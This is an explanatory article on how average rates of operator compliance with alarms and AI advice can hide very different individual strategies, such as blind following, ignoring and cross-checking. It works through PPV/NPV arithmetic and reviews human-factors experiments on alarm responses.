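# Average compliance with AI recommendations and the operator strategies it can hide

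## Following rates and what it means for an average to be well calibrated

In many jobs, a machine gives advice and a person, the operator, receives it and makes the final decision. The machine might be a smoke detector, a scanner that flags suitcases or an AI system that suggests diagnoses. Researchers who study such pairs usually measure the following rate, which is how often operators act in line with the advice. Studies tend to report it as an average over all participants.

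Suppose that an aid's alarms are right 70% of the time and that a group of operators acts on 70% of them. The two rates match, but this shows very little about whether any one operator trusts the alarm as much as it deserves, because the second rate is an average over the group. Everyone might act on roughly seven alarms in ten. Seven operators in ten might act on every alarm while the other three ignore them all. Or everyone might investigate each alarm and act on the ones that turn out to be real. A supervisor would want to train these groups quite differently but couldn't tell them apart from the average alone.

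### Alarms, silences and checks

An aid that can only sound or stay silent has four possible outcomes. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 university students such an aid. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while the aid told them whether a set of four photographs contained a threat, meaning a human figure. Over 100 trials, the aid performed as follows.

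| | Threat present | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 21 hits | 9 false alarms | 30 |
| No alarm | 11 misses | 59 correct rejections | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Someone who has to respond to the aid cares about the rows. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true:

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 21/30 = 0.70

The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are truly safe:

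NPV = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) = 59/70 = 0.84

Overall accuracy, 80 trials right out of 100, is a third number. So the claim that "the group's following rate matches the aid's accuracy" is ambiguous even before considering individual operators, because "accuracy" could refer to any of the three.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) points out that PPV and NPV depend on how common the critical event is, as well as on the aid itself. The aid in the table catches 66% of threats and sounds on 13% of harmless trials. If only 10 trials in 100 contained a threat, the same aid would produce about 6.6 hits and 11.9 false alarms. Its PPV would fall to about 36% and its NPV would rise to about 96%. A group that kept acting on 70% of alarms would go from well calibrated to badly overtrusting, although neither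 the people nor the aid had changed.

Because alarms and silences differ in value, responses to them need separate names. Joachim Meyer suggested a split in a 2001 experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, and three years later Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, set it out in full. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance means holding back as long as it is silent. A person who leaves the building when the smoke detector goes off is complying, and a person who sleeps soundly because it is quiet is relying on it. (In AI research "reliance" has a wider sense, the general tendency to follow advice.)

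According to Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on PPV and reliance only on NPV. Experiments support about half of this. In Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red or green cue before each grid. Compliance was about the same whether the NPV was 0.75 or 0.95, but reliance changed with the PPV. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students showed no reliance on green cues, even though the green cues were right 90% of the time. A following rate that combines responses to alarms with responses to their absence therefore mixes two behaviours that change for partly different reasons.

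Wiczorek and colleagues also measured both behaviours against a baseline. They recorded how readily students reported a threat without a cue, and counted only the change produced by a red cue as compliance. A plain following rate does not subtract this baseline, so it includes operators who would have reported the threat anyway.

Besides obeying or ignoring a recommendation, an operator can often look at the underlying evidence before deciding, an option Manzey and colleagues describe as cross-checking. With a remote smoke detector or a cockpit icing alert, there may be no evidence to look at. When there is, checking takes time away from other work. In the Michigan experiment, the students could see only one display at a time, so they had to leave the tracking task to look at the photographs, with a half-second delay when they switched.

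Acting on an alarm without looking is blind compliance, which Schuler and Yang define as a conditional probability:

blind compliance = P(operator reports a threat and does not cross-check, given an alarm)

An operator may have low blind compliance because they ignore alarms, or because they check the photographs every time and report exactly the threats that are there. Schuler and Yang call blind compliance below 10% "extreme disuse", which suits an operator who ignores alarms but poorly describes one who checks them all. The ordinary following rate has the opposite defect, since it counts checked and unchecked responses alike.

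### From individual rates to a group mean

To compute a group mean, researchers usually work out each operator's rate and then average the rates. If operator *i* acts on *k*ᵢ of *n*ᵢ alarms, then

*r*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ and group mean = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *N*

where *N* is the number of operators and *r*ₙ is the rate of the last of them. Take five operators who each meet the 30 alarms in the table and act on 30, 27, 24, 21 and 3 of them. Their rates are 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 10%, and the mean is 70%. Only one of the five follows at the group's rate.

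Averaging operators' following rates gives the same result as pooling all their decisions if each operator receives the same number of alarms, but the results can differ greatly if the numbers are unequal. If one operator acts on all 10 of her alarms and another on none of his 90, the mean of their rates is 50%, while the pooled rate is 10%. A paper that reports a single following rate should specify which of these it is.

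### Three claims that "calibrated" can make

Applied to operators and the 70% alarm, "well calibrated" can mean at least three things:

- Group match: the mean following rate is close to 70%.
- Individual match: each operator's own rate is close to 70%.
- Discrimination: operators act on the true alarms and leave the false ones alone.

The five operators above match as a group but not individually. Real groups can move towards the same pattern. In Schuler and Yang's study, mean blind compliance rose from 0.29 to 0.54 over the session, closer to the alarm's 0.70 but still well below it. By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 students were blindly complying with either more than 90% of alarms or fewer than 10%.

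Individual match sounds like a stricter standard, and it is, but it does not deliver discrimination either. Let *t* be the share of true alarms that an operator acts on and *f* the share of false ones. The operator's following rate is then

*r* = PPV × *t* + (1 − PPV) × *f*

With a PPV of 0.70, the rate is exactly 70% whenever 0.7*t* + 0.3*f* = 0.7, and many patterns of behaviour satisfy that equation. The table below shows some of them for 30 alarms, of which 21 are true. Ignoring a true alarm and acting on a false one count as equally bad.

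| Operator's behaviour | True alarms acted on (of 21) | False alarms acted on (of 9) | Following rate | Correct responses (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every alarm and judges correctly | 21 | 0 | 70% | 30 |
| Acts on 70% at random (expected values) | 14.7 | 6.3 | 70% | 17.4 |
| Acts on every false alarm and 12 true ones | 12 | 9 | 70% | 12 |
| Acts on every alarm | 21 | 9 | 100% | 21 |

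Three of these operators follow alarms at a rate exactly equal to the PPV, yet their correct responses range from 12 to 30. The operator who acts on every alarm has a following rate 30 percentage points above the PPV, but still does better than the one who follows 70% of alarms at random, a habit known as probability matching. A following rate that matches the PPV therefore does not guarantee better decisions than following every alarm.

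Perfect discrimination guarantees the other two properties, because *t* = 1 and *f* = 0 make every operator's rate equal to the PPV. Real people discriminate imperfectly, so their following rates can easily differ from the PPV. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked students to report when a hard-to-read gauge went out of range. For one group, the aid gave 40 true alarms and 32 false ones, a PPV of 56%. These students agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, an overall following rate of about 67%.

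Judged by the match alone, the students overtrusted the aid by about 11 points. Dixon and colleagues had better evidence and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The students took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for students whose aid never erred. Dixon and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the students were double-checking the gauge before agreeing, and described compliance in this group as low. A reader who had only the following rate could not choose between these conclusions.

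Statisticians make the same distinction for judgments of probability. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) scores people who judge whether pictured cells are blasts, a type of immature blood cell, and splits their Brier score (the average squared error of a probability judgment) into parts. One part measures calibration error, and another, resolution, measures how well the judgments separate blasts from other cells. Half the cells were blasts, so a person who answered "50%" every time would have no calibration error and a resolution of zero. The operator who follows 70% of alarms at random likewise has a well-calibrated average but does not separate true alarms from false ones.

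### Why a matching mean looked like good news

The idea that a group's mean following rate should match PPV comes from research on how people use automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. The right amount of use must then lie somewhere between the two. In 2004 *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, plotted the automation's capability on one axis and a person's trust on the other. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust and leads to misuse, trust below it is distrust and leads to disuse, and trust on the line is calibrated. If the axes are instead PPV and a group's mean following rate, a point on the diagonal seems to rule out both failures.

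The diagram does not support that last step. Lee and See were describing one person's trust, which in their account guides reliance but does not fully determine it. If one person overuses an aid and another underuses it, their errors can cancel, putting the average on the diagonal even though neither person is on it. In the founding papers, Parasuraman and Riley warned that large individual differences make automation use hard to predict, and Lee and See wanted trust to be calibrated, to have good resolution, and to track changes in the automation from moment to moment.

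Later work has kept the vocabulary and some of the ambiguity. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) equates misuse with overreliance and disuse with underreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) requires reliance to be "calibrated to the AI's capabilities", but its next sentence says users should rely on the AI when it is correct and refrain when it is not. The table of operators shows that these are different standards.

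Researchers have often measured calibration more loosely than either standard requires. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications and found that the most common test compares trust in a highly reliable system with trust in a less reliable one. Researchers call trust calibrated if people trust the more reliable system more. Wischnewski and colleagues object that people might still overestimate both systems. They found 18 papers that instead compared behaviour with an ideal level of reliance.

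In the most recent review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Of the 22 studies they analysed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong advice. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is another name for the following rate, and eight reported the switch fraction, which is how often people change an initial answer to agree with the AI. Raees and Papangelis state that neither fraction shows whether reliance was appropriate.

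The review's sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because it excludes studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. The review therefore cannot show how many papers still rely on an average following rate alone. Better measures are still averaged. If a group accepts 30% of an AI's wrong recommendations, each member may accept 30% of them, or 30% of the members may accept all of them while the rest accept none.

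## How unlike operators add up to the same average

A group's mean following rate is a weighted sum of the rates that its members' strategies produce. Let *w*ₖ be the share of operators who use strategy *k*, and *p*ₖ the rate at which those operators follow the aid. Then

μ = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

with the shares adding up to 1. Statisticians call such a group a mixture. Anyone who knows the strategies and their shares can compute the mean, but working backwards from the mean usually gives no single answer.

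Average compliance determines how many operators use each strategy when there are only two strategies and the researcher knows both rates. If everyone either follows every alarm or ignores every alarm, a mean of 70% requires 70% of the operators to be followers. If there is also a third strategy with a rate of 70%, any share of the group could be using it, from none to all, as long as the remaining operators split seven to three between following every alarm and ignoring every alarm. Each further strategy adds another share that the mean leaves undetermined, and researchers seldom know the rates in advance.

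### Two populations with the same alarm

Suppose an alarm has a PPV of 0.70 and its operators never check it. In population A, every operator is a probability matcher who acts on a random 70% of alarms. In population B, 70% of the operators act on every alarm and 30% act on none. Mean compliance is 0.70 in both populations, since B's mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.

Mean accuracy does not separate the populations either. A correct response means acting on a true alarm or ignoring a false one, so an operator who acts at rate *p* without knowing which alarms are true has

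accuracy = 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

A matcher therefore gets 58% of alarms right. In B, the operators who always act get 70% right and those who never act get 30% right, so the mean is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58. The averages match because accuracy is a straight-line function of *p*, so a group's mean accuracy depends only on its mean following rate. Any group of operators who don't check, and who follow this alarm 70% of the time on average, will average 58% correct.

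The difference between the populations shows when the same operator faces several alarms. The chance that a matcher acts on ten false alarms in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. For a randomly chosen operator in population B, it is 70%, because seven in ten act on every alarm. The table also includes a third population, whose members check every alarm and judge it correctly.

| | A: all match | B: 70% always, 30% never | C: all check |
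|---|---|---|---|
| Mean compliance | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Chance that an operator acts on ten false alarms in a row | 3% | 70% | 0 |
| Chance that an operator ignores ten true alarms in a row | 6 in a million | 30% | 0 |

Operators in both A and B act on an average of seven of the ten false alarms. In A, nearly everyone acts on between four and ten of them, while in B everyone acts on either all ten or none. If one person covers a night shift with ten real emergencies, a matcher from A will almost certainly respond to at least one, but an operator from B has a 30% chance of responding to none.

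### How far apart the operators can be

The mean does put a limit on how much operators can differ. A following rate lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the rate itself. The variance of the rates is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, which gives

variance = mean(*p*²) − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The two sides are equal only if every operator's rate is exactly 0 or 1. With a mean of 0.70, the variance can be at most 0.21, a standard deviation of about 0.46. Population B reaches that maximum, and A has a standard deviation of zero.

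| Group with a mean of 70% | Standard deviation of the rates |
|---|---|
| Everyone follows 70% of the time | 0 |
| Half follow 90% of the time, half 50% | 0.20 |
| Half follow 70% of the time, 35% always, 15% never | 0.32 |
| 60% always follow, 20% follow half the time, 20% never | 0.40 |
| 70% always follow, 30% never | 0.46 |

A standard deviation close to its maximum therefore implies that almost everyone is at one extreme or the other. The gap between μ(1 − μ) and the actual variance equals the group's average of *p*(1 − *p*). For an operator whose rate is between 10% and 90%, *p*(1 − *p*) is at least 0.09. If the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.45, the gap is 0.0075, so at most about 8% of the operators can be in that middle range. If the standard deviation is only 0.40, more than half could be.

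The ceiling also depends on the mean. At a mean of 0.95 it is 0.22, so a standard deviation of 0.20 again means that at most 8% of operators can be in the middle. At a mean of 0.70, the same standard deviation could come from a group in which nobody is extreme, as the second row of the table shows.

All of this concerns true rates, but observed rates also vary by chance. In the extreme case, where a study gives each operator only one alarm, every observed rate will be 0 or 1. The standard deviation of those rates will then be at its maximum whether the operators come from A or from B.

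### When to always comply, and when never to

Nobody in population A is using the best policy available. To find that policy, suppose that an operator can only act on an alarm or ignore it, and has no information beyond the alarm's PPV. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, follows a proposal by Yang and assigns a value to each outcome: *V*hit for acting on a true alarm, *V*CR for ignoring a false one, and costs *C*FA for acting on a false alarm and *C*miss for ignoring a true one. The expected payoffs are

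acting: PPV × *V*hit − (1 − PPV) × *C*FA

ignoring: (1 − PPV) × *V*CR − PPV × *C*miss

Let *M* = *V*hit + *C*miss, which is the difference the operator's choice makes when the alarm is true, and let *F* = *V*CR + *C*FA, the difference it makes when the alarm is false. Acting pays more than ignoring when PPV × *M* is greater than (1 − PPV) × *F*, or

PPV > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Above this threshold the operator should act on every alarm, and below it on none. Acting on a random share of alarms cannot do better, because it yields a weighted average of the payoffs from acting on all and acting on none, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. The share makes no difference only at the threshold, where the two payoffs are equal.

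If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. An alarm with a PPV of 0.70 exceeds it, so always complying is best. If missing a true alarm is nine times as bad as acting on a false one, as it might be with fires, the threshold falls to 0.10. If acting on a false alarm is four times as bad as missing a true one, the threshold rises to 0.80, and the operator should ignore the same alarm.

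When all operators face the same stakes, the operators in population B who always comply are using the best policy, and those who never comply are using the worst. Training could get the 30% who never comply to always comply. Mean compliance would then rise from 0.70 to 1.00, which looks like overtrust, but mean accuracy would rise from 58% to 70%.

The option of checking changes the answer. Assume that a check always reveals the truth and costs *C*check. Its payoff is PPV × *V*hit + (1 − PPV) × *V*CR − *C*check. Comparing this with the other two payoffs, Schuler finds that checking is best when

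*C*check / *M* < PPV < 1 − *C*check / *F*

If all four values and costs are one point and a check costs half a point, the operator should check whenever the PPV is between 0.25 and 0.75. At a PPV of 0.70, checking every alarm earns an average of 0.50 points per alarm, always complying earns 0.40, and matching earns 0.16. Perfect checking and matching, the best and worst of these three policies, both result in following 70% of alarms, which equals the PPV.

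Schuler's wording is less clear than the inequalities. Schuler advises operators in the middle range to comply at a rate that matches the PPV and otherwise to cross-check. Complying blindly with 70% of alarms and checking the other 30% would earn only 0.43 points, so the derivation supports this advice only if "complying" means acting on alarms that a check has confirmed.

### Matching as a theory of what people do

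Psychologists know probability matching mainly from tasks in which a person repeatedly predicts which of two events will come next. If one event occurs 70% of the time, predicting it every time works best. A matcher predicts it about 70% of the time and does worse. Schuler describes a continuing debate over whether matching is a sophisticated response to uncertainty or a limit on human reasoning. The threshold rule assumes that PPV is stable and that alarms follow no pattern, so a person who suspects otherwise has some reason to vary their responses.

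Applied to alarms, the theory predicts that each operator's following rate will be near the PPV. Group data cannot confirm this, even if the group's mean rises and falls with the PPV across conditions. For example, operators might judge an alarm system by its first alarm and never revise that judgment, following every later alarm if the first was true and none if it was false. About 70% of them would become permanent followers at a PPV of 0.70, and about 40% at a PPV of 0.40. The group's mean would then track the PPV in every condition, even though no operator was matching it.

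Researchers therefore have to look at each person's rate. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) did this for 138 students and reported that about 90% matched and about 10% used an all-or-none strategy. If that classification is right, the group pattern in their data mostly held for individuals too, and operators like those in population A do exist.

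The classification matters because an operator who avoids the extremes isn't necessarily a matcher. If an aid is right 75% of the time, someone who acts on half its alarms isn't at either extreme, but a matcher would act on about three quarters of them. Short sessions also don't measure an individual's rate very precisely. Over 30 alarms, a matcher whose alarm is right 70% of the time will usually act on 16 to 26 of them, and someone whose true rate is 60% will often fall in the same range.

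In some models, "matching" also refers to a different behaviour. In one that Schuler takes from Bartlett and McCarley, the operator defers to the aid with a probability equal to its accuracy. If the operator uses their own judgment the rest of the time, it will often agree with the aid anyway. With an accuracy of 70% and agreement on 60% of the remaining cases, the operator's rate of following the aid is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 88%, so an operator who matches in this sense will appear to follow the aid far too often.

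### Older warnings about group averages

Experimental psychologists ran into the same difficulty in the 1950s, when they used average learning curves to test theories about individual learners. Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024) recount that debate, including William Estes's 1956 paper on group curves, in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*. Estes and others worked out which mathematical laws keep their form when researchers average over people. Linear laws do, so if every person's response time rises linearly with the number of items in memory, the group's average does too. An average of exponential curves instead tends towards a power function, a result that *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) extends to other learning and forgetting curves. When people forget exponentially at different rates, the fast forgetters soon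 have little left to lose and most of the remaining memories belong to the slow ones, so the group's forgetting slows down more than any one member's does.

The same applies to following rates. The mean following rate and the mean accuracy of operators who don't check are linear in the individual rates, so the average rate is enough to calculate them correctly. The chance of acting on ten false alarms in a row is not linear, and calculating it from the mean rate, as 0.7¹⁰, gives a badly wrong answer for population B. Averaging can also hide how individuals change over a session. The rise in mean blind compliance among Schuler and Yang's 41 students could have come from a gradual rise in every student, or from about ten students switching abruptly from never complying to always complying.

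Multiplying average rates also gives misleading results when the rates are correlated across operators. Suppose half the operators check 10% of alarms and act on 90% of those they leave unchecked, while the other half check 90% and act on 10% of the rest. All checks are correct. On average, operators check 50% of alarms and act on 50% of those they leave unchecked. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate that the group acts on 25% of false alarms. The true figure is 41%, because the operators who rarely check are also the ones who usually act on unchecked alarms.

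Erdfelder and colleagues defend pooling data across people for models that explain responses by a tree of hidden mental steps, each with its own probability. In their simulations, estimates from pooled data were trustworthy under fairly general conditions. They add that pooling can even be the better choice when each person supplies only a few responses, because individual estimates are then unreliable. In these cases pooling recovers the mean of the individual probabilities, but a sound estimate of that mean doesn't show that anyone is near it.

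Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, objected to averages on different grounds. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, a commentary on a set of conference papers, Newell (1973) argued that people can use different methods for the same task and that experimenters need to know which one a person is using. His rule was "Never average over methods", because doing so produces "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity". In one of his examples, on how quickly people recognise small numbers of objects, the time per object was 66 milliseconds in one analysis but dropped to 25 once the experimenter separated out the trials with eye movements and looked at a single person.

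Newell's text is an argument with illustrations and contains no new experiment. Its rule still applies almost word for word, because complying blindly, ignoring and checking are different methods of responding to an alarm. A group mean that equals the PPV could also well be a spurious regularity. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, a 1994 paper on judgments of similarity, gives a clear example of this problem by showing that two standard models often fit averaged data very well even when they fail to fit any individual's data.

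Robert Siegler then showed experimentally that average solution times can fit a single method even when children use several. Psychologists had long believed that first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one, so that a child works out 3 + 6 by thinking "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and average times did. They did so again in a 1987 experiment that Siegler (1988) summarises in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*. But Siegler had also asked the children how they solved each problem, and they reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. They described five approaches, and most children used at least three.

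Children's accounts of their own thinking could be wrong, so Siegler compared them with their solution times. The accounts evidently reflected real differences in how they solved the problems. On trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the theory explained 86% of the variance in solution times, but on the other trials it never explained as much as 40%.

For following rates, this finding is more worrying than population B. The counting theory had fitted individual children's times as well as group times, so plotting each child separately would not have exposed the error. Similarly, an operator who follows 70% of recommendations might comply with all of them during busy periods and check them during quiet ones. Only a record of what the operator did on each trial would reveal this mixture, because separating the operators would leave it intact.

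More recent critics have asked when a finding about a population holds for its members. Peter Molenaar brought the concept of ergodicity from physics into psychology in 2004 to answer that question. A process is ergodic if observing many people at one moment gives the same statistics as observing one person for a long time. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, set out two conditions: the process must not change over time, and everyone must have the same distribution of responses, including the same personal mean. Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, credit Molenaar with showing that results rarely transfer between analyses of many people and analyses of one person unless unrealistic assumptions hold.

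The conditions are mathematical, so they also apply to following rates. Population A meets both. Population B fails the second, because any one operator's rate over a year would be either 100% or zero, never 70%. Schuler and Yang's students fail the first condition as well, since their behaviour changed during the session.

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how far real data depart from this ideal. They used six existing datasets in which people had repeatedly reported their moods or symptoms, or had their heart rate recorded. They calculated statistics for each person over time and for the whole group at each occasion. The individual and group means agreed for 14 of the 15 variables. Correlations between variables differed about two to four times as much from person to person as the group's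 correlations did from occasion to occasion.

The agreement between means is less reassuring than it seems, because in most of the datasets both calculations averaged nearly the same table of numbers, once by person and once by occasion, so their results had to be close. The two means would agree exactly in Population B, where operators' personal rates average 70% and 70% of operators act on any given alarm.

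The differences in correlations are better evidence. In one sample, the within-person correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across people. With about 130 reports per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, so most of the variation must reflect real differences between people.

None of these datasets involved people using an aid, so the size of the differences cannot be applied to following rates. But it is still risky to read a group correlation as a fact about individuals. Fisher and colleagues give the example of typists. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Likewise, even if operators who trust an aid more also follow it more, raising one operator's trust might not raise that operator's following rate.

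## Alarm experiments in which the group matches reliability and individuals do not

Experiments with alarms can test directly whether a group's pattern holds for its members, because each operator responds to many alarms of known reliability. In the earliest large experiment, the pattern held for most members. Bliss and colleagues interrupted 138 undergraduates with alarms during a demanding task that required quick hand-eye coordination. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and they came in three levels of urgency, each with its own colour and aircraft cockpit sound. The researchers classed about 90% of the students as matchers and about 10% as all-or-none responders. According to Schuler, the all-or-none responders chose sensibly, ignoring alarms when 25% were true and following them when 75% were true.

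In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the paper, Bliss (1993) reported that, besides the alarm's reliability, its importance and the difficulty of the main task had modest but significant effects on these students' response rates. The main finding was still that the typical individual behaved like the group, though later experiments mostly contradict it.

### Alarms that operators cannot check

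Manzey and colleagues expected to find matchers too, at least for alarms with PPVs between 0.3 and 0.7. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of finished product. When the system flagged a container, the student had five seconds to send that container for rework or let it pass, and nothing on the screen showed whether the alarm was true. The experimenters varied how often the product was faulty, which gave five groups alarms with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9.

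The students learned how reliable their alarm was from 100 practice trials, with a buzzer after every mistake, and then from a table of the system's actual hits, misses and false alarms. A right response earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the best policy was to act on every alarm if the PPV was above 0.5 and on none if it was below.

For PPVs up to 0.5, the group means at first looked like almost ideal matching. The table below breaks them down for the second block of 100 trials. The counts for each group follow from the totals and test statistics that Manzey and colleagues report. The group means are approximate because they are calculated as if operators at the extremes acted on every alarm or none.

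| PPV | Operators | Ignored at least 90% | In between (their mean rate) | Acted on at least 90% | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 (20%) | 1 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 (47%) | 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 (66%) | 1 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 (84%) | 6 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

At a PPV of 0.3, the group acted on about 30% of alarms, closely matching the PPV. But five of its 11 members ignored nearly every alarm, one acted on nearly every alarm, and the other five acted on 47% on average. Across all five groups, 35 of the 56 students either acted on or ignored at least 90% of alarms. At PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9, a student who matched the PPV would do much the same, but so did 17 of the 34 students in the three groups between those values. The mean response rate came closest to the PPV in the groups with PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5, whose members differed most. At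 0.7, where nobody ignored the alarms and most students used the best policy, the mean exceeded the PPV by more than 20 percentage points.

The students in between could still have been matchers, so Manzey and colleagues compared their rates with the PPV. In every group, these students acted on more alarms than matching would predict, by 10 to 17 points. The gap was largest at a PPV of 0.3. It was not statistically significant there, but a test on five people can easily miss a gap of that size. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm and compromised between responding to it and doing their other work.

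### Alarms that operators can check

Bliss returned to the question in 2003 with data from seven earlier experiments, some of which let participants check whether an alarm was true. According to Schuler, Bliss counted the participants who followed every alarm and those who ignored every alarm. Manzey and colleagues report that these two types made up 0 to 12% of participants in the experiments that allowed checking and up to 52% in those that did not. All the alarms had PPVs between 0.50 and 0.75, so the results don't cover the much less reliable alarms that are common in real workplaces.

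In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, another 80 students did the same job but could also open a menu and inspect an image that always showed the correct answer. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Students rarely ignored alarms without checking them. Among the 32 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block, and none ignored 90%. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7. Even at 0.9, only five of 16 students complied directly with nearly all alarms in the second block, and the rest checked a substantial share before deciding.

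A group average that matches the PPV means something different when participants check the alarms. At a PPV of 0.1, students in the second experiment responded correctly to 98% of alarms, so their following rate must have been between 8% and 12%, within two points of the PPV. The corresponding group in the first experiment was also fairly close, at about 15%, but seven of its 12 members ignored nearly every alarm.

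Checking alarms made students more accurate but reduced how much other work they completed. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, students placed an average of 60.5 correct orders for chemicals, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. Students were also less willing to risk an error by ignoring an alarm than by following one. Ignoring an alarm at a PPV of 0.1 and complying with one at a PPV of 0.9 both carry a 10% chance of error, and both errors lose the same number of points. Yet students checked nearly all alarms in the first case and complied with most without checking in the second.

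The last two experiments, with 60 students each, tested how readily people give up checking alarms. Nearly doubling the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task reduced it more. Direct compliance became the most common response at a PPV of 0.7, and at a PPV of 0.1, three of 12 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. Access to evidence therefore makes people less likely to follow or ignore alarms blindly, but a heavy workload partly reverses this.

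### How operators diverge during a session

The Berlin experiments compared at most two blocks, so they show little about how people arrive at a strategy. Schuler and Yang divided their 100 trials into quarters. Their 41 students could check the alarm, which had a PPV of 0.70, but had to learn its reliability from feedback after each trial.

| Trials | Mean blind compliance | Standard deviation | Complied blindly with over 90% | Complied blindly with under 10% | In between |
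|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 4 | 19 | 18 |
| 26–50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| 51–75 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 76–100 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 16 | 15 | 10 |

The differences between students grew as the mean moved towards the PPV. With a mean of 0.54, the standard deviation can be at most 0.50, so the final value of 0.46 is close to the maximum. Schuler and Yang concluded that the group appeared to be matching while most individuals were not. Each quarter contained only seven or eight alarms on average, so "over 90%" usually meant all of them, and a few students who were matching could have fallen in the extreme columns by chance.

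The running text of the paper swaps the final two counts, giving 15 high compliers and 16 low ones. The paper's own statistics show that this is an error. McNemar's test compares how many people enter a category with how many leave it, and the reported value for high compliers, 7.56, is possible only if the count rose from 4 to 16, with 14 students becoming high compliers between the first and last quarters and two of the original four ceasing to be. The p-value for low compliers, 0.39, fits eight students leaving that category and four joining it, which is a fair amount of movement even though the total stayed nearly constant.

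The number of students who relied blindly on more than 90% of silences rose from 8 to 20. Mean blind reliance rose from 0.44 to 0.65, still well below the NPV of 0.84.

The low compliers are harder to interpret because that category includes both students who ignore every alarm and students who check every one. Schuler and Yang concluded that most operators eventually either follow the automation or discard it, but an operator who checks every alarm is still using the alarms as a prompt to look.

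### Separating checkers from ignorers

Schuler fixed this problem in a larger experiment with the same tasks, counting blind compliance, cross-checking and ignoring separately. The 125 students were in five groups of 25, each with an alarm of different reliability. The table gives the results for the last 25 trials, with "nearly always" meaning at least 90% of alarms. The last column estimates the ordinary following rate, which also includes alarms that students acted on after checking them. This estimate assumes that checked alarms were true as often as other alarms and that students responded correctly after a check.

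| PPV | Mean blind compliance | Nearly always complied | Nearly always checked | Nearly always ignored | Estimated following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 17% |
| 0.33 | 0.18 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 36% |
| 0.46 | 0.29 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 59% |
| 0.57 | 0.53 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 76% |
| 0.67 | 0.54 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 83% |

In the group with a PPV of 0.57, mean blind compliance ended at 0.53, close to the PPV. Eight students nearly always complied, eight nearly always checked, and nine did some of each or varied in other ways. No student ignored the alarm nearly every time. The same was true in the group with a PPV of 0.67, the closest to that of the alarm in the earlier study, and students in that group blindly ignored only 2% of alarms. So most of the 15 low compliers among the 41 students were probably checking.

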